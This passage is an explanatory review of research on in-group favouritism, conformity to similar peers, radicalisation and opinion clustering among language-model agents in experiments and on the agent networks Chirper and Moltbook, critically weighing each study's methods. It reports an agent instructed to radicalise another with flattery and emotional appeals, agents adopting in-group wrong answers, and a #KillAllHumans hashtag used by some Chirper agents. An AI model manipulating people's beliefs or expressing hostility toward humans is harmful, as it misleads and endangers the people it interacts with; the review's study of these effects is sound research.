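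Chen also offered agents a free move to another group. No agent accepted on eight models, and at most 10% did on six more, even though some of the other groups were richer. About 90% of the reasons agents gave for this apparent loyalty concerned belonging, typically that members had returned their favours. When Chen moved agents to a new group anyway, those on 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. Agents also turned against their own group after two of its members had targeted them for five rounds while the rest went along with it. On 14 models, at least 92% of these agents then gave up three of their ten points to leave.

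The results are less certain for smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history for GPT-4.1-mini, but the effect persisted in nine stronger models under every wording tested. Most comparisons also used only four to eight simulated societies per model.

Agents can also develop favouritism from experience, without training on text about groups. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that learned from images and rewards alone. They developed biases based on colour as they became familiar with one group. Enough good experiences with the other group removed the bias, but it took longer to remove than to develop.

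### Whose wrong answers agents accept

Favouritism matters more for opinions if agents also believe their own group more readily. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested whether they do. They gave each agent a persona, a short description of a person such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values evidence. One agent answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw the answers of two others, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona, and answered again. The researchers used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

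When both peers gave different wrong answers, agents more often adopted the one from the similar peer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the gap was 0 to 4.3 percentage points when the two peers were almost equally similar to the agent. It grew to 20.3 to 35.5 points when one was nearly identical to the agent and the other completely different. The effect was smaller when only one peer spoke. A similar peer's wrong answer raised GPT-4o's error rate by 20.1 points, compared with 14.2 points for the same answer from a dissimilar peer.

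In the conflict that gives the paper its title, one peer was right and the other wrong. When the peers differed most in similarity, GPT-4o was right 87.0% of the time if the similar peer had the correct answer and 58.0% if the dissimilar peer did, only slightly above the 52.8% it scored when both were wrong. Qwen3-8B gained more from a correct dissimilar peer, which raised its score from 28.1% to 49.8%.

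The experiment is good evidence that agents weigh answers by who gives them, but weaker evidence of tribal loyalty. An agent playing someone who values evidence has a reason to trust another such person, even without group loyalty. The personas combine similarity with skills and ways of thinking, so the experiment can't separate loyalty from a judgement about who is likely to be right. In line with this, GPT-4o favoured similar peers most in the academic subjects where it was least accurate by itself.

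Lei and colleagues also tried three prompts to reduce the bias in GPT-4o. Telling the agent to judge each answer only by its factual correctness, and not to be influenced by a shared background, helped most. Asking it to argue for and against both answers helped less, and asking it to imagine the views of a logician and a sceptic helped least. Hiding the peers' personas nearly eliminated the bias, since the agent could no longer tell who was similar to it.

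*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models using both real and meaningless groups. The models answered questions from nine tasks after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. Without group labels, they switched from their own answer to the majority's 13.3% of the time. The table shows how often they switched with labels.

| Groups | Majority from own group | Majority from the other group |
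|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |

The paper's title is therefore only partly right about model families. Models clearly discounted a majority that the prompt presented as GPT models, but their greater trust in their own family could be due to chance. That greater trust is statistically significant only when one unusually conformist model is excluded. The other family was always GPT, so the discount may reflect what the models had learned about GPT in particular. The blue and green groups avoid that problem, and they produced the largest discount.

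Ignoring outsiders was useful here because the majority was always wrong, but it would do harm if the outsiders were right. A single correct peer could even increase conformity, which rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer came from the other. A correct peer from the majority's own group made almost no difference. In the classic experiments with people, by contrast, one correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

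Asking models to reason step by step removed most of this bias. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7%, and on average models no longer conformed significantly more to their own group, or significantly less to the other, than they did without labels. Small effects persisted for the blue and green groups. Telling models that their peers were safety-aligned changed overall conformity but not the favouritism.

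Labels may also harm joint work. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models cooperated less when shown each other's model names in games where the team succeeds or fails together. It also used wrong and neutral names to separate the effect of the label from that of recognisable writing styles.

### The "tribes" of the resource game

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) makes the boldest claim about tribes, based on a game in which agents can't favour anyone. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource, such as energy. An agent scored a point if it made a request and total demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. Agents saw the total demand in recent rounds but didn't communicate or know that the others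 were language models.

With four agents and a capacity of two, the system is overloaded whenever three or four agents make a request. If each agent decided by coin flip, this would happen in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, or 31.25% of rounds. It happened in 53.8% of rounds with small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and in 72.5% with larger ones such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers caution that the runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

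The agents were told to maximise their own points, not to match the results of coin flips. Against three coin-flippers, an agent that makes a request wins half the time, and one that holds back wins one time in eight. If all the agents made requests more often until both choices won equally often, each would make a request about 65% of the time, and overload would occur in about 57% of rounds. The small models came close to this. The large models did worse, with overload in 72.5% of rounds, but agents acting independently would produce the same rate if each made a request 74% of the time. High overload therefore doesn't require agents to coordinate, let alone form tribes.

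Mori and Johnson found their three types by pooling 154 agents from 43 runs and having an algorithm sort them into three clusters by behaviour:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% |

These are patterns of behaviour, not groups with mutual loyalty. Agents of the same type mostly took part in different runs and never met. Even those in the same game could not recognise, help or trust each other. The types also partly reflect the personalities the researchers assigned. Of the agents prompted to be cautious and avoid crowds, 58% became conservative, while 73% of those prompted to be optimistic became opportunistic. By the definition used here, the game produced no tribes. It also produced no opinion clusters through interaction, because the agents expressed no opinions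 to each other.

The follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), does have groups, but a rule creates them. It used seven agents based on six small, old models, with GPT-2 used twice. Each model predicted the next round's demand, and a separate number determined how strongly its agent followed or opposed that prediction. In the most elaborate version, an agent whose loyalty to its tribe fell too low moved to the tribe whose members' numbers best matched its own. The agents usually formed two opposing tribes of three, with one agent left over.

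When capacity was scarce, tribes reduced overload because at most three or four agents acted together instead of all seven. When capacity was plentiful, tribes made overload slightly worse. These results show how tribes might affect a shared resource, but they don't show that language models form tribes. Johnson's abstract describes the tribes as forming spontaneously, but Johnson acknowledges in the paper that the rule for grouping agents is outside the models and that whether agents would form such groups by themselves is an open question.

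### Reinforcing a belief an agent already holds

Groups can also become more extreme without any loyalty, if like-minded agents strengthen each other's beliefs. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied this between two agents, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. One agent played one of 3,309 personas based on people from a US social survey. The other had instructions to make the persona's belief more extreme over 30 turns. In some conversations it reinforced a belief the persona already considered important, and in others it promoted one the persona considered unimportant. In control conversations it discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

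Every five turns, the target agent answered questions that measured six things: how important the belief was, how much warmer the agent felt towards supporters than opponents, how much money it would commit, how much time it would commit, whether it accepted violent protest, and whether it would go to war for the belief. The researchers subtracted the controls before comparing reinforcement with a new belief. For example, if importance ended 0.5 points above its control with reinforcement and 0.2 points above its control with a new belief, the additional effect of reinforcement would be 0.3 points.

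Both approaches made the agents more extreme, and reinforcement had the larger effect on all six measures. The influencing agent's tactics included emotional appeals, flattery and criticism of opponents. All worked better than neutral discussion, but none was best on every measure.

The difference between the two approaches was already present at the first measurement. Seckin and colleagues attribute this to the agents' existing preference for the important belief. But that preference should also appear in the neutral conversations, so subtracting those controls should have removed it. The two kinds of belief also differed in subject. The unimportant ones came from a list of trivial statements, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches, so it may be harder to provoke a strong reaction to them.

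Reinforcement also affected a related belief but not the unimportant one. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents have connected systems of beliefs. However, some of the related beliefs almost restate the original ones. For example, one agent believed that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness.

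Many of the beliefs were equally mild, so agents that said they would fight for them were probably role-playing to some extent. The experiment still shows that repeated agreement can make an agent's stated beliefs more extreme than a neutral conversation does, which is the right comparison for a test of echo chambers. But one agent had instructions to radicalise the other, and agents that merely share an opinion may have no reason to push each other further.

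## Agent-only social networks in operation

AI agents post, reply and vote on two public social networks, Chirper.ai and Moltbook, without a researcher choosing the topic. So far there is little evidence that these agents form opposed opinion camps like those in some designed simulations. Agents on Chirper were only slightly more likely to be connected to agents on their own political side than to agents on the other. The main Moltbook studies compared the content of posts and the behaviour of agents but didn't measure political opinions, so they can't show whether such camps exist there.

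### Who runs the agents

On Chirper, a person creates an agent by writing a short description of its identity, interests and personality, and the platform runs it. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the agents used several language models. At each step, the software prompts an agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying, following another agent, searching for posts by keyword or reading what is popular. The agent has a memory of its past posts and actions, and every prompt includes the agent's description. An agent described as a cat lover will therefore probably search for cats and meet other cat lovers, even if it has no preference for similar agents.

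Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with communities called "submolts". Officially, humans can only watch. Each agent has an owner, who sets it up outside the platform, usually with the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and claims it with a post on X. The agent then checks the site about every half hour. Its instructions and memory depend on its owner, and it may spend the rest of the day on that person's work.

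Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports. The site is still running as part of Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them human-verified. The two most detailed studies of its agents use data from its first month, before Meta bought it, so they may not describe the network well now.

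### Similar neighbours on Chirper

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirper agents between April 2023 and May 2024. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its content, then averaged these for each agent. Agents were 1.22 times as similar to others in their community of follow ties as to random agents outside it, and 1.91 times as similar to agents they followed as to those they didn't. The paper describes the 1.91 figure as a greater likelihood of following similar agents, but its formula compares average similarities.

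The researchers made the second comparison month by month to check that agents were already alike when they connected. But they compared agents by their average posts and don't report excluding posts written after the connection, so influence could contribute to the result.

To test for influence directly, Hashemi and Macy measured how similar connected agents were as their ties got older. Similarity rose about sixfold in a year, even among the 4,805 agents created without a description. But the test did not compare them with unconnected agents over the same period. The agents' posts also became easier for a detector to recognise as AI-generated, so the style of the whole population may have been changing. New underlying models could have the same effect on every agent, connected or not. If agents that became less similar stopped following each other, the oldest ties would mostly be between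 similar agents. Hashemi and Macy call their evidence consistent with influence and say that a causal claim would need a different design.

### Left and right on Chirper

Less than 1% of all posts were labelled liberal or conservative. Hashemi and Macy found 168,591 posts that contained a political term. GPT-4o mini labelled them, and people decided the unclear cases, which gave 42,627 liberal and 16,548 conservative posts. The network analysis uses the 1,988 agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, 1,678 of them liberal and 310 conservative.

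| Measure | Chirper | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Assortativity by political side | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Same-side ties, relative to expectation | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Cross-side ties, relative to expectation | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| "Polarization" | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |

The paper concludes that agents cluster less by political side than people do but are more polarised. The polarisation score is weak evidence of greater polarisation because it measures how one-sided an agent's follow ties are. If the score runs from 0 (balanced) to 1 (all on one side), random ties in a population that is 84.4% liberal would give about 2 × (0.844 - 0.5) = 0.69. Most of the reported 0.78 could therefore come from the liberal majority.

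The low number of cross-side ties is also less striking than it looks. In this population, about 26% of random pairs would be cross-side, so a ratio of 0.34 means that about 9% of ties were. Measured against headcount, the assortativity formula given earlier would yield

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.737}{1 - 0.737} \approx 0.66$$

which is higher than the figure for people. The reported 0.13 is much lower because assortativity takes its baseline from the number of ties each side has. The figures are compatible if liberals, 84% of the agents, had about 94% of the ties. Each conservative agent would then have had about a third as many ties as each liberal one. Conservatives were probably rare among agents' contacts mainly because they had few ties of any kind, and only slightly because agents preferred their own side.

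The results therefore suggest a well-connected liberal majority and a poorly connected conservative minority. Hashemi and Macy could predict an agent's political side somewhat better when they added its neighbours' posts and leanings to its description, which raised a standard accuracy score from 64 to 69 out of 100. Either homophily or influence could explain this improvement. Hashemi and Macy did not test whether agents' political views became stronger among like-minded contacts, so the study can't establish that there was an echo chamber.

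The agents seemed more divided about humans than about politics. GPT-4o mini scored posts about humans as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (-1), and the agents' average scores peaked near both ends. But an agent with one such post can only average -1, 0 or +1, and the paper reports no minimum number of posts, so some of the division may come from agents that mentioned humans once. The hashtag #KillAllHumans involved 91 agents, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights.

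### A stable average on Moltbook

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days. The average content of posts soon became almost identical from day to day, while individual posts remained very different from each other. The similarity between a post and its ten closest neighbours rose for about three days and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that Moltbook's average content stabilised without its posts becoming homogeneous.

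This is good evidence that posts were not all converging on the same subjects, but much weaker evidence against opposed camps, because two such camps of constant size would also produce a stable average and very different individual posts. The method also captures subject matter better than stance, so a post for a new tax and a post against it may count as similar. An average over thousands of posts tends to be stable even when individual agents are changing.

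Li and colleagues also followed individual agents. For agents with at least ten posts, the first and second halves of their posting history differed only modestly, and the most active agents changed least. The changes had no common direction and didn't bring agents closer to the average. When an agent commented on a post, its own later posts became no more similar to that post than to a random one from the same day.

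A few accounts may distort that last result. The ten busiest wrote about 42% of all comments. The busiest wrote 166,624, or roughly one every six seconds for twelve days, which is unlikely to be conversation. If these accounts also wrote enough posts to enter the analysis, they could hide real influence among ordinary agents. Twelve days is also a short time for opinions to change, although agents in some simulations split within ten rounds.

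Li and colleagues found no consensus among agents about reputation. They published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which differed from each other. The most central accounts also changed from day to day. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared memory, a plausible explanation that they did not test. They also did not examine whether agents shared beliefs or agreed about anything else.

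### Do upvotes change what agents post?

Approval could create camps on Moltbook if agents learned to repeat whatever their community liked, as in the model by Banisch and Olbrich. The evidence on whether they do is contradictory. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,335 agents up to the end of February and report that the agents responded strongly to upvotes. Li and colleagues found no such response.

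Li and colleagues tested whether an agent's next posts resembled its recent popular posts more than its unpopular ones, then repeated the calculation with the votes randomly shuffled. The real votes predicted the agents' later content no better than the shuffled ones.

Feng and colleagues instead measured how many of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% for the agents with the most total approval and fell to about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking. They treat a share above 50% as a sign that the reward increased posting. But if the most popular of $n$ posts is equally likely to be any of them, the average share that comes after it is

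$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This is 0% for an agent with one post, 33% with three and 45% with ten, so the 35% is about what chance would produce for agents with three or four posts. The 60% is above chance, but it could also arise if early posts had more time to collect votes.

Agents' posts also became less similar to their self-descriptions after each agent's most popular post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the 9,214 agents tested showed a decline. Feng and colleagues attribute this to social rewards. However, in an analysis that did not consider votes, they also found that similarity declined steadily during agents' first week. To separate the effect of approval from this general decline, they would need to compare the change after popular posts with the change after ordinary ones.

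The agents' personas had little influence on their posts in any case. The researchers paired posts and comments with random agents' descriptions and set a threshold for a match that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. Only 5.8% of posts exceeded it when paired with their own author's description. Moving away from a persona is also different from moving towards a group's opinion. Li and colleagues' study is the better test of whether approval changes content, because it compared real votes with shuffled ones, and it doesn't support the idea that upvotes sort agents into camps.

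### Norms, spam and an unusual network

In 130 of the 189 larger communities that Feng and colleagues studied, a language model identified at least one group of posts that seemed to follow a clear norm. Some of these apparent norms may be templates that owners or software supplied, since about 30% of post titles appeared at least three times.

A surge of automated mbc-20 messages, used to trade a token, gave a better test of whether agents defend their norms. On 9 February, these messages made up 96% of all posts. They reached 47 of the 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the messages in such communities, 305 of which were complaints. Some came from communities the messages had not reached.

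These complaints are the closest the Moltbook studies come to evidence of group loyalty, but they don't establish it, because agents may object to spam without favouring their own community. Hostility did appear to spread within discussions. On hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were also hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, though a contentious subject could also have provoked both the post and the comments.

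Most agents had few opportunities to influence each other. About 86% took part in only one community, but this may reflect how little many agents posted rather than echo chambers. Only 2.9% of the connections between agents involved comments in both directions, and replies to replies were rare.

In Feng and colleagues' data, 65.6% of Moltbook posts received no comments. The token messages probably explain most of this. They made up 57.2% of posts, and if none of them received a comment, only about 20% of the remaining posts went unanswered. That is close to the 19% in Li and colleagues' data, which end the day before the spam outbreak.

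Other features of these networks resemble those of human networks. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that activity on Moltbook was very unequal and that attention to posts faded over time, much as in human communities. But upvotes increased less than proportionally with the size of a discussion, unlike on human platforms. On Chirper, unusually many agents had 10 to 25 ties, and paths between agents were about as short as in a random network. None of these features shows whether connected agents share opinions.

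### Do agents carry their owners' views?

Agents could divide along their owners' political lines even if they don't influence each other. An owner can describe their politics in the agent's instructions, and an agent with memory may pick them up from daily use. A study of behavioural transfer on Moltbook matched 10,659 agents with their owners and found a correlation of only 0.061 between their political leanings, so owners' politics accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in agents' politics (0.061²).

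Among the 29 pairs in which both the human and the agent took a clear side, the correlation was 0.676. If the two sides were equally common and each person or agent were counted only as left or right, this correlation would mean about 24 of the 29 agents shared their owner's side. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.84.

The larger problem is how these pairs were selected. They are 0.3% of the sample, and they qualified only because the agent had expressed a clear political position. Owners who care enough about politics to tell an agent to campaign are especially likely to be included. Other agents might ignore their owners' views, or disagree with them, if asked about politics. Leaving out everyone near the middle also tends to raise a correlation, because the remaining people and agents are further apart.

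The weak overall correlation shows that owners' politics were rarely visible in their agents' leanings, but it doesn't prove that agents are independent of their owners. In the other 10,630 pairs, the owner, the agent or both took no clear side, and an agent that never discusses politics may still have adopted its owner's opinions. Testing for this would require asking all the agents the same political questions and comparing their answers with those of a fresh agent on the same model.

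### How much do humans steer?

The main objection to treating Moltbook as a society of agents is that people wrote or requested many of the posts. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that one dramatic viral post came from a person who had exploited a security flaw to post as an agent. A Wired journalist also posted directly by copying the commands agents use. The site later added a puzzle to keep humans out, but a person can have an AI solve it.

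Control of the agents was also concentrated. In February 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 each. If one person gives 88 agents the same instructions, the agents will form a cluster without influencing each other. An analyst who treated them as independent would greatly overestimate the evidence for that cluster.

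*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), by Ning Li, used the timing of activity to try to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour. According to Feng and colleagues, it found that humans had started many of the viral phenomena. Timing helps because an agent that checks the site on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person's requests come irregularly. But it can't fully show who chose the content, since an agent may post on schedule and still be following its owner's instruction to promote a token or defend a political party.

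Steering by human owners could make agents look unresponsive in the tests by Li and colleagues, because an agent with fixed instructions will keep posting about the same subject whatever others write. It could also make agents look responsive to upvotes if owners see a popular post and ask for more like it. Complaints about token messages may partly reflect the owners' irritation. Any camps on Moltbook could also reflect divisions among the owners, so researchers would need to examine the agents' instructions before attributing camps to interaction between agents.

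Chirper is less exposed to this problem because the platform runs the agents after their creation. People still influence the agents through the descriptions they write. If people create more liberal characters than conservative ones, the network will lean left before any agent has read another's post.

### Why simulations find sharper camps

The biggest difference between these networks and the political simulations is probably the topic. In the simulation by Piao and colleagues, every agent argued about a single political issue in every round. On Chirper, fewer than 1% of posts clearly took a liberal or conservative side. Agents can't form camps over an issue they aren't discussing, and the live networks don't show what would happen if a political issue such as abortion became their main topic.

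Memory also works differently on the live networks. Agents in that simulation carried a stated opinion and its supporting reasons from each round to the next, so small changes could add up. Moltbook agents may remember much more, but most of it could concern their owners' work, and nothing requires them to record what they think of a political argument. Chirper agents remember past posts and also see their original description every time. Either arrangement could keep an agent's politics from changing, but no study has tested this by varying memory on a live network.

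The underlying models also matter. The agents in Piao's main simulations all ran on one model and shared its biases, whereas Chirper used several models and Moltbook owners can choose their own. This variety could keep agents from all drifting in the same direction, but it could also create clusters without any interaction, if agents on one model lean left and agents on another lean right. The Chirper and Moltbook analyses described here don't compare agents by model, so they can't rule this out.

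Finally, the simulated agents had to reconsider their opinions every round, whereas a Moltbook agent can ignore everyone and its owner can overrule it. Researchers could test how much this matters with an experiment on a live network. With the owners' consent, they could randomly assign agents to read political posts from one side, both sides or neither, keep the agents' instructions fixed, and ask them the same questions before and after. If the agents' opinions still hardly changed, the camps in simulations would probably depend on instructions that agents in ordinary use don't have.
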